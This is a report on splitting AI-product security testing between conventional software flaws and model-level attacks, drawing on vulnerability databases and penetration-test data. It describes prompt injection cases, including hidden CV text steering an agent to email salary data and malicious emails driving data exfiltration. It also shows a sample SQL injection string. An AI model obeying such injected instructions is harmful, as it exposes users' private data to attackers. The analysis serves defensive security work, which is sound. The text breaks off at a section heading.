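# Dividing security testing of AI products between ordinary software flaws and attacks on the model

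## The two kinds of attack and the dispute over which to test first

Security testing of an AI product means attacking it with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Most of these products contain a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text by predicting what comes next. A good deal of ordinary software surrounds the model. Microsoft therefore describes two kinds of attack, one using methods that work against any application and the other giving the model malicious instructions.

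A *conventional flaw* is a weakness in software or configuration that an attacker can exploit without influencing the model's behaviour, such as a page that doesn't check who is requesting it. A *model-level attack* uses the model's inputs, context or training data to make it behave as the attacker wants. Most of the dispute concerns one such attack, *prompt injection*, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

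A company can pay for only so many days of testing, so time spent rewording prompts leaves less for testing access control. Some practitioners would test for conventional flaws first because those cause most known breaches. Others expect manipulation of models to cause more breaches than conventional flaws as models gain tools, or suspect that it is already common and nobody is looking for it.

Companies buy security testing of AI products under two names. A *penetration test* is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system and report its weaknesses. *AI red teaming* is adversarial testing of an AI system, usually including attempts to manipulate the model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who reported on Microsoft's work on more than 100 generative AI products, say it probes both safety and security. In conference slides, Bryan (2024) divided AI red teaming into "full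 stack" work, which relies on traditional security skills, prompt injection work on the model's inputs and outputs, and work on responsible-AI harms. A full-stack red team may spend its time much as penetration testers do, so the name on the contract does not determine how testers divide their time.

Either exercise produces a list of *findings*. A finding is one weakness, normally with a severity rating based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. Many testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and labels anything from 9.0 up as critical. They also classify each weakness by type using the standard catalogue, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), which lists SQL injection as CWE-89. The share of findings that the company later fixes is the *remediation rate*.

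### One product, part by part

A hypothetical company sells a recruiting assistant. Employers upload CVs and ask about candidates in ordinary language, and the assistant ranks the candidates and emails them on request. The company wrote the web application but rents the model from an outside provider, which narrows what the company must test. Bozdemir writes in *The AI Security Playbook* that, for hosted models, the provider secures the base model and its platform, while the product company is responsible for its own prompts, code, data and tool permissions.

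A recruiter logs in through the web front end and asks which of this week's applicants know a certain programming language. The browser passes the question to the API, the interface through which programs reach the server. The server checks the recruiter's account, pulls matching passages from a retrieval store (a searchable database of CVs) and combines the company's standing instructions, the question and the passages into one text, called a prompt. The model then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool such as the email sender, and ordinary code carries out that request. Everything runs on cloud servers, and an attacker has openings at each stage.

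| Part | A conventional flaw | A model-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | The page runs a script that someone placed in a CV (cross-site scripting) | A user types instructions that override the company's own |
| Accounts | The server accepts a login session that should have expired | Injected instructions act with the rights of whoever is logged in |
| API | Changing a number in a request brings up another employer's candidate (broken access control) | An attacker sends thousands of reworded prompts until one works |
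| Prompt assembly | A caching bug puts one customer's records into another's prompt | Hidden text in a CV enters the prompt beside the company's instructions |
| Model | The secret key for the model provider sits in code that every browser downloads | If the company retrains the model on user feedback, an attacker submits feedback that skews the rankings |
| Retrieval store | The database has no rule that keeps customers' rows apart | An attacker plants a document that matches many likely questions |
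| Tools | The code that fetches a candidate's portfolio link also fetches internal network addresses (server-side request forgery, CWE-918) | Injected text makes the model email candidates' data to a stranger |
| Hosting | An outdated library rebuilds stored objects without checks and runs an attacker's code (unsafe deserialization) | Injected text reaches the servers through any tool that runs code |

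The hidden text in the CV is an *indirect* prompt injection because it arrives in content that the model reads, whereas in a *direct* injection the attacker types into the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form early and demonstrated it on real systems, including Bing Chat. An indirect attacker needs no account, because anyone who can apply for a job can submit text that the model will read.

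### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose the recruiting assistant looks up a candidate by pasting the user's text into a query, between the quotation marks of `WHERE name = ''`. A user who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the database returns everyone. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the query with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the user's text separately as a value. The database then compares the text with names and never executes it, whatever it contains.

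A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder. The model receives the company's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it works with, and predicts the next token from all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reviews the usual countermeasures: marking which part is data, training the model to favour the developer's instructions, and detecting suspicious input. These make a successful attack less likely, but they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. Bozdemir, whose employer HackerOne sells security testing, calls prompt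 injection the new SQL injection, but the comparison applies only to how the attack gets in, not to how developers can fix it.

The two kinds of attack also differ in what testing can establish. A tester can read the code and confirm that a query is parameterised, but testing for prompt injection only gives an estimate of how often attacks succeed. *Prompt injection is overrated*, an undated essay on a personal blog, uses the example of a model that fails once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, a tester who makes 100 of them has about a 10% chance of seeing even one success, while an attacker who makes 5,000 has a better than 99% chance. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a chatbot that passed its tests but revealed its secret instructions two days after launch, in response to a rewording that the automated suite had never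 tried. NVISO adds that older methods still work on the layer around the model, including authentication, input validation and rate limits. A rate limit would also make those 5,000 attempts much harder.

### Agents and excessive agency

The severity of an injection depends on what the model can trigger. An *agent* is a system whose model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The recruiting assistant becomes an agent when it is allowed to send email without being asked. David C equates the potential damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, so the same line of hidden text can be a nuisance in a chatbot and a critical finding in an agent.

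*Excessive agency* means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of leading security risks, describes an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The developer chose a mail extension that can also send messages, so a malicious email can induce the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any of three changes would stop the theft without changing the model's susceptibility to such emails: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only permissions, or a rule that the user must press "send".

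### The case for conventional flaws first

The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk by Microsoft's AI red team, acknowledges that prompt injection gets all the attention but says that traditional security failures are "still top billing". Tamagna-Darr (2024) warns in *To Secure the AI Attack Surface, Start with Fundamental Cyber Hygiene* that teams can get bogged down in injection and overlook flaws that are equally dangerous and easier to exploit. Suiche (2026) makes the most forceful recent version of this argument in *Legacy security is the real enterprise AI bottleneck*, which reviews a run of breaches and exposures at AI companies and attributes them all to familiar classes of bug, including broken access control, secrets in browser code and unsafe deserialization.

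Besides the breach record, conventional flaws are also worth testing first because they can be exploited every time, regardless of how a model responds to a prompt, and repairs last. Fixing them may also make many prompt injections harmless. *Prompt injection is overrated* gives the hypothetical example of a car dealer's agent that sells a car for $1 because the model passes the customer's price to the purchasing API, which accepts it. The API should have looked up the price itself, and a customer could have sent it the same request without the model. On this view, most injections that do real harm depend on a traditional vulnerability.

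Its supporters allow exceptions. The same essay accepts that injection is a real danger where a model has wide powers and acts out of the user's sight, as in AI browsers. The BlueHat India abstract lists two cases under traditional failures, but one of them is code execution through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and that attack goes through the model. Tamagna-Darr, who works for the security vendor Tenable, relied partly on doubts about whether injection was practical, and those doubts date from October 2024, when far fewer products could act on their own. Suiche is also promoting a company with a rival way of connecting agents to data.

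If this position is right, most compromises of AI products, even those with agents, will not have required an attack on the model. Testers should find serious conventional flaws quickly, and fixing those flaws should make most of the injections they demonstrate harmless. A series of serious breaches at companies whose access controls worked as designed would be strong evidence against this position.

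### The case that model manipulation will dominate

A successful prompt injection used to produce a bad answer but can now start a chain of real actions, according to Ariel Fogel of the security firm Pillar Security, whose talk Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Familiar defences may not work against these attacks. Fogel said that in some cases a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack required. Writing for Google's browser team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to every browser that acts for its user, since instructions placed in an advert or a customer review can lead the browser to make a payment. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes the security technologist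 Bruce Schneier as saying that no agentic system is secure against such attacks. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, draws on a competition that collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts and expects people to get hurt soon.

These writers do not think the small number of recorded breaches so far weakens their case. David C points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after a great many websites had come to rely on databases and while few of them were protected. Prompt injection could follow the same pattern if developers build applications without considering it.

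So the share of serious incidents caused by attacks on the model should rise over time, fastest in products whose agents hold private data and read outside content. Better models should make these attacks succeed less often, but a patient attacker's success rate should stay well above zero. If agents spread widely for several years and the share of incidents stays flat, the forecast is wrong. A team that accepts the forecast still doesn't need to spend all its testing time writing attack prompts. David C recommends ordinary, deterministic limits on what the system can do, and checking those limits is largely conventional work.

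### The case that attacks on models go unseen

An injected instruction can arrive in a normal email. The agent then uses its own valid login to make a call it has permission to make. Airia argues that an injection leaves no trace in the usual logs because security monitoring records network traffic, logins and application errors, but not prompts, retrieved passages or the actions an agent attempts. Obsidian Security's *What Is Prompt Injection in AI Agents?* (2026) says the gap is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Security teams can see what staff type into a chatbot, according to the paper, but almost nothing of the instructions an MCP server sends to an agent. Both firms sell products to address the problem. NVISO also says that injections are hard to detect, because they often look like legitimate input.

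If they are right, the breach record that supports testing conventional flaws first partly reflects what companies log. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP also thinks public counts understate the risk, but because teams work hard to stop the attacks, not because they miss them.

The claim that attacks on models are going unseen can be tested. If it is right, companies that start recording prompts and tool calls should discover successful injections they had been missing. Decoy agents on the open internet should attract working attacks, and investigators who re-examine old cases should sometimes find a manipulated model behind a breach first attributed to a stolen password. If companies with thorough monitoring find almost nothing, that would be evidence that the attacks are rare. The claim is about attacks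 happening now, whereas the forecast about agents could be right even if there are few attacks today.

### Attacks that use both

Many attacks need both an ordinary software flaw and a weakness in the model. In the recruiting assistant, a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it, using the search tool to request every applicant's salary history. The search tool returns the data because it runs under an account that can read all customers' records. The model can then email the data to an outside address because the email tool accepts any recipient. Blocking the injection, narrowing the account's access or restricting the recipients would each prevent the theft.

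An *LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only if the model takes part, for example by generating the harmful code or tool call. One test is whether the attacker could have done the same with the model switched off. In the $1 car case, the customer could have called the API directly, so the flaw is conventional. The salary theft relied on an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, because a job applicant has no other route to the search tool. Even so, a penetration tester who reviewed the account's permissions could have found the decisive weakness without writing a prompt.

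Sorting incidents by how the attacker got in therefore produces a higher count of model-level attacks than sorting them by what the company had to repair. Forecasts have the same problem. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit access control weaknesses and prompt injections. The announcement of Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026) instead describes these attacks as exploiting access control issues, with prompt injection as a primary route. The salary theft would count under either wording, and both camps could cite it as an example of the kind of attack they want to test for first.

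## What vulnerability databases show

Software flaws are better documented in public than attacks on models. A reported flaw in a program that other people install usually receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. If the program is open source, GitHub often also publishes an advisory with the affected versions, a severity rating and one or more types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Two research groups have used these records to study what goes wrong in software built around language models, and each camp can find support in the results.

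### Familiar weaknesses

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They searched for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", which also brought in software that has little to do with language models. After reading the documentation of all 133 affected packages, they judged that 84 exist mainly to run or coordinate an LLM. Another 16 are general tools, such as databases, that often appear alongside one, and the remaining 33 are unrelated.

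Testers have known these CWE types for years. Code injection (CWE-94) is the most common, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialization have 22 each, cross-site scripting has 19, and SQL injection has 11. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to LLMs and concluded that existing methods of analysing code remain relevant.

Counts of CWE types support testing for conventional flaws first, but less strongly than they seem to. A CWE type describes the defect in the code, and the person who files the advisory chooses it from an existing catalogue. Suppose a hostile prompt leads a model to call a tool with a shell command hidden in one of the arguments. The advisory will probably list command injection, because the tool should have checked its arguments, and the count won't show that the attack came through the model.

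To find what the CWE types miss, Shifat and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out those for unrelated packages. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory using OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for LLM applications, and 37 advisories had more than one label. Supply chain risk, which comes from a component or model made by someone else, was the most common at 44%, followed by excessive agency at 20% and prompt injection at 18%.

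The supply chain figure is hard to interpret because every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other developers install, so almost any of them could receive the supply chain label. The most common CWE types among advisories with this label are operating-system command injection and missing authentication, which attackers can usually exploit without involving a model.

Of the 18 advisories with a prompt injection label, 13 also have one for excessive agency or for improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it. In one of them, an attacker's text shapes the arguments that the model passes to a tool, and the tool executes them unchecked. Of all 100 advisories, 29 have at least one of these three labels. That is a rough upper estimate of how often the model played a part, since annotators could apply the labels to flaws that an attacker can also exploit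 without the model.

### One flaw under two schemes

Both of Shifat and colleagues' counts include a flaw in spacy-llm, a Python package that adds language models to text-processing software. The package builds its prompts by filling gaps in text templates. Templates can also contain expressions, small pieces of code that the program evaluates as it fills the gaps. Version 0.7.2 didn't restrict what those expressions could do.

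An attacker who can supply the template can write an expression that runs a command on the server. Snyk's *Template Injection Affecting spacy-llm package* (2025) demonstrates this with a command that looks up the current user's name. The name appears in the finished prompt, so the command runs before the model receives anything. The attack works with any model, and the attacker doesn't need to influence the model.

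GitHub's *Spacy-LLM Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CWE-94 and as CWE-1336, the more specific type for template engines. Shifat and colleagues use the flaw to illustrate both CWE-94 and OWASP's supply chain risk. They also present it as an example of exposure through a model, arguing that the attack travels through prompt templates and generated content. The demonstration doesn't support this, because the attack would work with the model switched off. It is a conventional flaw in a package that serves a model.

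The same bug can appear as an old weakness in one chart and as one of the top risks of LLM applications in another. Either way, a tester could find it by comparing the product's installed packages with a list of vulnerable versions. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.3.

### Flaws that need the model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) starts by separating two categories that the OWASP labels blur, LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. The second category covers flaws in the same kinds of system, but an attacker can exploit them without the model.

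The LiLCVE dataset began with a search of three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. Removing duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers then traced how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation in each case and whether a model has to act along the way. They judged 116 to be LLM-related, of which 75 were ecosystem flaws and 41 were LLM-in-the-loop. The dataset sorts the 41 by what the model contributes.

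| Category | Flaws | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | Writes code or a formula that the application executes |
| Generated queries | 7 | Writes a database query that the application runs |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | Chooses a tool, or fills in its arguments, for a privileged action |
| Output rendering | 4 | Produces web content that the application displays unsafely |
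| Output parsing or dispatch | 3 | Produces structured output that a parser or handler processes unsafely |

CVE-2025-46725 belongs to the largest category. It affects a document question-answering agent in Langroid, a Python framework for building LLM applications. Some questions require a calculation, which the model writes into a field of its query plan. Langroid passed the contents of that field to an evaluation function in pandas, a library for working with tables, and the function executed them. An attacker could therefore take over the machine by asking a question that led the model to write a malicious expression into the field.

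This attacker can fill in the field only through the model. Yet MITRE's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in LanceDocChatAgent through vector_store* (2025) lists the flaw as CWE-94, the same type as the one in spacy-llm. The CWE label therefore doesn't show whether exploiting a flaw requires the model.

The repair was also ordinary. From version 0.53.15, Langroid sanitises input to the evaluation function, and its documentation warns developers about the risk. Executing text that an outsider can influence is a well-known mistake, but to spot it here, a tester reading the code would have needed to realise that an outsider can influence what the model writes.

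### What share depends on the model

The 41 flaws are either a tiny share of the problem or a large one, depending on what they are divided by.

| Group of vulnerabilities | Model needed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those found in the 230 components | 41 | 2,888 | 1.4% |
| Those judged LLM-related | 41 | 116 | 35% |
| An earlier dataset of flaws in the LLM supply chain | 11 | 1,229 | 0.9% |

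The 230 components range from LLM tools to general computing frameworks, so the 1.4% describes the flaws a company takes on through its dependencies when it builds an AI product. Most of those flaws would exist even if chatbots did not. The earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, has an even lower share, partly because its records go back to 2008, long before anyone built LLMs into products.

The 35% comes closer to what a team wants to know about the part of its product that handles the model, but it depends on the strict filter Ma and colleagues used to choose the 116. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories for LLM packages in about a year, almost twice as many as Ma and colleagues accepted from 2023 to 2025. A looser filter would have added mostly ecosystem flaws and lowered the percentage. But Ma and colleagues also left a flaw out of the LLM-in-the-loop group when the evidence was insufficient,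 so 41 is a conservative count.

Neither percentage can be used directly as a share of testing time. In a 20-day test, flaws that need the model would get a little over two hours at 1.4% and seven days at 35%, although both percentages are based on the same 41 flaws.

### Severity and repair

Model-dependent flaws might deserve more attention than their number alone would justify if they do more damage. Twenty-one of the 41 (51.2%) are rated critical. It is unclear how far this exceeds the share among other flaws, because Ma and colleagues give two sets of differences and don't explain the discrepancy. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5% higher than for LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3% higher than for conventional ones. In the body, the differences are 28.8% and 35.1%.

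If these are percentage points, the abstract implies that about 36% of LLM-ecosystem flaws are critical, while the body implies about 22%. A sample of 41 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so the smaller gap could be due to chance. Some excess is also to be expected, since nearly half the flaws in the sample let an attacker get generated code executed, and code execution tends to score near the top of the scale.

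Severity ratings vary between databases. The Langroid flaw scores 8.1 (high) in its CVE record, which uses version 4 of the scoring system and takes into account that nobody had reported an exploit. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-46725* gives it 9.8 (critical) under version 3. GitHub rates the spacy-llm flaw as high, but *CVE-2025-25362* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists it as critical. A team that weights its testing by severity should check which version produced the scores.

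Flaws that need the model also seem harder to fix, at least for software agents. Ma and colleagues tested five repair agents with four models. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every variant of the attack and left the program's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the LLM-ecosystem flaws. Newer models would probably repair more of both.

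Part of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups. Before any adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for several factors, including programming language, severity and year, the odds were 22% lower. They don't say whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. They also report a larger gap of 15.5 points against conventional software, but most of those comparison scores come from SWE-bench, which tests repairs of general software problems rather than vulnerabilities.

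The developers' patches suggest why the agents struggled. The median patch for an LLM-in-the-loop flaw changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for an ecosystem flaw. In LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, a model could use the ATTACH command in an SQL query to create files on the server. A repair agent's fix blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries that happened to contain "attach". The developers instead made the database block the action, however the query was worded.

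For these tests, Ma and colleagues fed the software fixed malicious outputs in place of a live model's and checked whether the downstream code handled them safely. Testers can do the same if they assume that an attacker can make the model write anything. They can then test a tool or a database connection directly with hostile values, without spending hours looking for a prompt that works.

### Advisories for a single agent

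Both studies pool many kinds of software, most of which can't act on its own. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can. It takes messages through services such as Telegram and Slack and can run commands on its owner's computer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system at fault.

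Only 11 of the flaws (2.3%) concern the context window, the text that the model reads. One of these let information attached to a Slack channel enter the model's standing instructions. Another 121 concern the gateway that authenticates and routes connections, and 119 concern the connections to messaging services. At least 13 of the messaging flaws arose because OpenClaw compared a name that users can change with the owner's list of approved senders. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could pass as an approved sender named Alice by renaming their account "alice".

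The advisories are sorted by where the flaw is, not by how an attacker reaches it, so the counts may overstate how far conventional flaws dominate in agents. A further 185 advisories concern the code that dispatches tool calls, filters commands or confines them to a container. All of that code handles requests from the model, so an attacker may have to manipulate the model to reach some of the flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues don't count how many.

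The low count for the context window is also partly a result of the project's own rules. OpenClaw's security policy puts "prompt-injection-only attacks" out of scope unless they also bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. Tricking the assistant into misusing a tool it has permission to use therefore doesn't qualify for an advisory.

Users' complaints give a different impression of the same product. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and identified 521 instances of CWE weaknesses. Access control problems made up 35.3% and injection of all kinds 16.7%. Of the injection problems, Reddit users mostly described prompt injection, while GitHub issues more often described missing input checks. Developers and users may disagree about what to test first partly because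 they read different reports. Akhond and colleagues didn't confirm that attackers could exploit the problems, so these figures measure what people reported, not how many exploitable flaws exist.

### What the records leave out

Public databases mainly cover software that other people install, and Shifat et al. and Ma et al. both studied open-source packages. Code that a company writes for its own service rarely appears in these databases. If the recruiting assistant shows one employer another employer's candidates, the developers fix the bug on their server, and customers have nothing to update. The databases therefore miss many conventional flaws, including the broken access control that Suiche found in breaches at AI companies.

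Vulnerability databases also omit some attacks on models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack agents from all three companies and steal API keys and access tokens. The agents worked through GitHub Actions, a service that automates software tasks. Anthropic paid Guan $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so a search of the databases would not find these attacks.

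Even a complete database would be hard to use for this purpose, because neither GitHub's advisories nor CVE records have a field for whether a model takes part in the attack. Five people had to read through the vulnerabilities to produce Ma and colleagues' figure of 41. The existing labels are also becoming less complete. The US standards agency NIST adds severity scores and CWE types to a national database of CVEs. Since 15 April 2026 it has done this only for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited or that affect federal or critical software, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026). Future counts will rely more on labels supplied by the people who report the flaws or predicted by software.

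Finally, a recorded vulnerability gives attackers an opportunity that they may not use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the Langroid flaw on the day it was published and judged that an attack could be automated and would give complete control, but it listed exploitation as "none". Exploit Intel gives the flaw 0.41% on a standard scale that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days, and Snyk gives the spacy-llm flaw 0.14%. An attack requires the model for only one of these flaws, but at least one database rates each of them critical, and on these estimates attackers will probably ignore both.

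## What penetration tests and red teams find

Penetration testers see much of what vulnerability databases miss. They attack finished products, including code that a company wrote only for its own servers, and they can report a successful prompt injection whether or not it would qualify for a CVE. But clients keep the reports confidential, so outsiders rely on summaries from testing firms and on one long account from a company that tests its own products.

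### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Some were models that customers use over the internet, and others were applications built around a model.

One of the team's eight lessons is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. The testers found an existing type of risk in an application that used AI to process video. When they scanned the services it relied on, they found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. They uploaded a malicious playlist file and watched the application's replies for details of the company's internal network. This attack, a server-side request forgery, didn't involve the model, so an ordinary penetration tester could have found the flaw. The product's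 developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

In another operation, the attack depended on the model. Prompts in a language with little training data got the model to reveal the names of internal Python functions. An indirect injection then made it write a script that called those functions, and running the script extracted users' private data. Tighter limits on what a generated script could call might have protected the data even though both attacks on the model worked.

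Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count their findings by type of flaw. Their charts show the share of each year's operations that looked for security problems, the share that looked for harmful content, and the kinds of product the team tested. The five case studies can't show how common each type of flaw is, because the team chose them as illustrations. Four concern harmful or biased output, and the fifth is the FFmpeg flaw. Without a count, nobody outside Microsoft can check the same team's statement at BlueHat India that traditional failures are "still top billing". The paper does report that injections hidden in documents worked in a variety of operations.

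The team's more useful advice here is to choose tests by starting from the harm an attacker could do and working back to the ways of causing it, leaving out attacks that can't work on the product. For example, some large models can follow instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A small model may not be able to, in which case testing it with encoded instructions would waste the testers' time.

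### What counts as an LLM finding

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes more detail than most of its competitors. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that Cobalt's testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM tests as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) gives the second figure as 13%. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses Cobalt's data, says the full dataset covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Neither company says how many of those tests were of AI products.

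"LLM findings" covers anything testers report in a product that contains an LLM, not only attacks on the model. The most common finding in 2024 was SQL injection, according to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) has newer figures, with severity ratings, but only for flaws specific to LLMs.

| Type of flaw | Share of findings, 2024 | Share of findings, 2026 dataset | High-risk share of that type, 2026 dataset |
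|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | not given | not given |
| Insecure handling of model output | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | not given | not given |
| Overloading the model (denial of service) | 5.5% | not given | not given |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% | not given | not given |
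| Excessive agency | not given | 4% | 37.5% |

SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, both conventional flaws, made up 29% of the 2024 findings. The full conventional share may be higher, since the published list leaves out a third of the findings. At least 58% of the findings in the 2026 dataset fall into LLM categories, and Cobalt doesn't say what the rest are.

Cobalt doesn't give the number of findings either, but the percentages imply a minimum. The smallest total that produces all seven of the 2024 figures is 165, which would mean 32 SQL injections and 19 prompt injections. For the 2026 dataset, the smallest total that fits is 402, including 151 prompt injections. Larger totals are possible, but if the 2024 sample was that small, a few badly written applications could have put SQL injection at the top. Cobalt also describes insecure plugin design and model theft as rare but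 catastrophic, because half of those findings were high risk. At 0.5% of the total, half could mean one finding out of two.

Prompt injection's share more than tripled between the two datasets. Products may have become easier to manipulate as they gained tools, but clients may also have started buying a different kind of test. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advises companies to treat AI testing as a discipline separate from their web and API tests. A client who follows this advice will probably see fewer SQL injections in the AI test report, even if the product has just as many.

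The prompt injection category is also broad. In one of Cobalt's examples, testers got an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction. In another, they got a fraud detection system to reveal personal data and the structure of its customer database. The second company's fixes included limiting the model to the data it needed, which is conventional access control.

### Prompt injection at BreachLock and Kroll

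BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) draws on 4,970 tests over 12 months and treats AI tests as a separate category for the first time. Its best-known AI result is a figure of 28% for prompt injection, but BreachLock defines this figure inconsistently. On one page it is the share of applications tested, and in the charts it is the share of findings. Another table reports prompt injection in 42% of applications.

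The figure is probably a share of findings, because BreachLock's charts divide the results among the ten categories in OWASP's list for LLM applications, and the ten shares add up to exactly 100%. Shares of applications would normally add up to more, since one application can have several kinds of flaw. Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) repeated the figure as a share of applications.

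The ten categories account for everything in the charts, so BreachLock must have either filed conventional flaws under LLM headings or left them out. It clearly filed some, since broken access control appears under sensitive information disclosure, and missing security headers (protective settings that a web server sends to browsers) appear under misinformation. BreachLock also reports that every AI application it tested had at least one flaw from the OWASP list, which is less alarming if a missing header counts as one.

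BreachLock doesn't say how many AI applications it tested. If they are the smallest category in its breakdown of tests, at 2%, there were about 100. Its chief executive calls the sample "early".

In one BreachLock test, the testers used prompt injection to make a model call one of its functions with an internal address, and so reached the company's private network. This is server-side request forgery, as in the FFmpeg case, but a tester would find it only by trying to manipulate the model or by checking which addresses its functions accept.

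Kroll, a risk consultancy, completed more than 100 assessments of products with generative AI components in 2025. Its *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that these assessments "frequently" found prompt injection, but gives no rate. The consequences vary widely in its examples. A retailer's refund system approved a claim without the required manual review after testers wrote text over the image of an invoice. At an online pharmacy, testers got past a filter meant to block prompt injections and made a chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. A third client's AI telephone agent could see customers' transactions and reset their passwords. Kroll warns that an injection there could disclose the transactions, but doesn't report that its testers managed it.

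### Why the high-risk shares mislead

BreachLock's testers rated 12.7% of their findings from AI tests as high or critical, well below Cobalt's 32%. Both firms say that AI tests have a higher share of serious findings than any other kind of test they run, so that ranking is better supported than either percentage.

Even the ranking doesn't show that AI products have a larger number of serious flaws, because the percentage of findings that are serious also depends on how many minor flaws the testers report. BreachLock's tests of all kinds produced an average of 107 findings each, about one of them high or critical. More than half of all findings were failures of encryption, such as expired certificates, which are numerous in tests of large networks. A test of a chatbot has far fewer certificates to check. If one test reports 25 flaws, three of them serious, and another reports six, two of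 them serious, the high-risk shares are 12% and 33%, although the first product has more serious flaws. Neither Cobalt nor BreachLock publishes the number of serious findings per AI test, which would show whether AI products have more of them.

Prompt injection doesn't seem to explain why such a large share of the findings in Cobalt's AI tests are high risk. Cobalt's testers rated 34.4% of prompt injections as high risk, barely above the 32% for all findings in AI tests. If both percentages describe the same set of findings, about 31% of the flaws that Cobalt doesn't name must also be high risk. In that case, the excess is spread across the AI tests, as it would be if they reported fewer trivial flaws.

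Cobalt also points out that the ratio between AI tests and others has held for two years, and concludes that early inexperience can't explain it. But the 2025 edition used AI tests from 2022 onwards and the 2026 edition covers five years of testing, so the two may share much of their data.

### Findings that stay open

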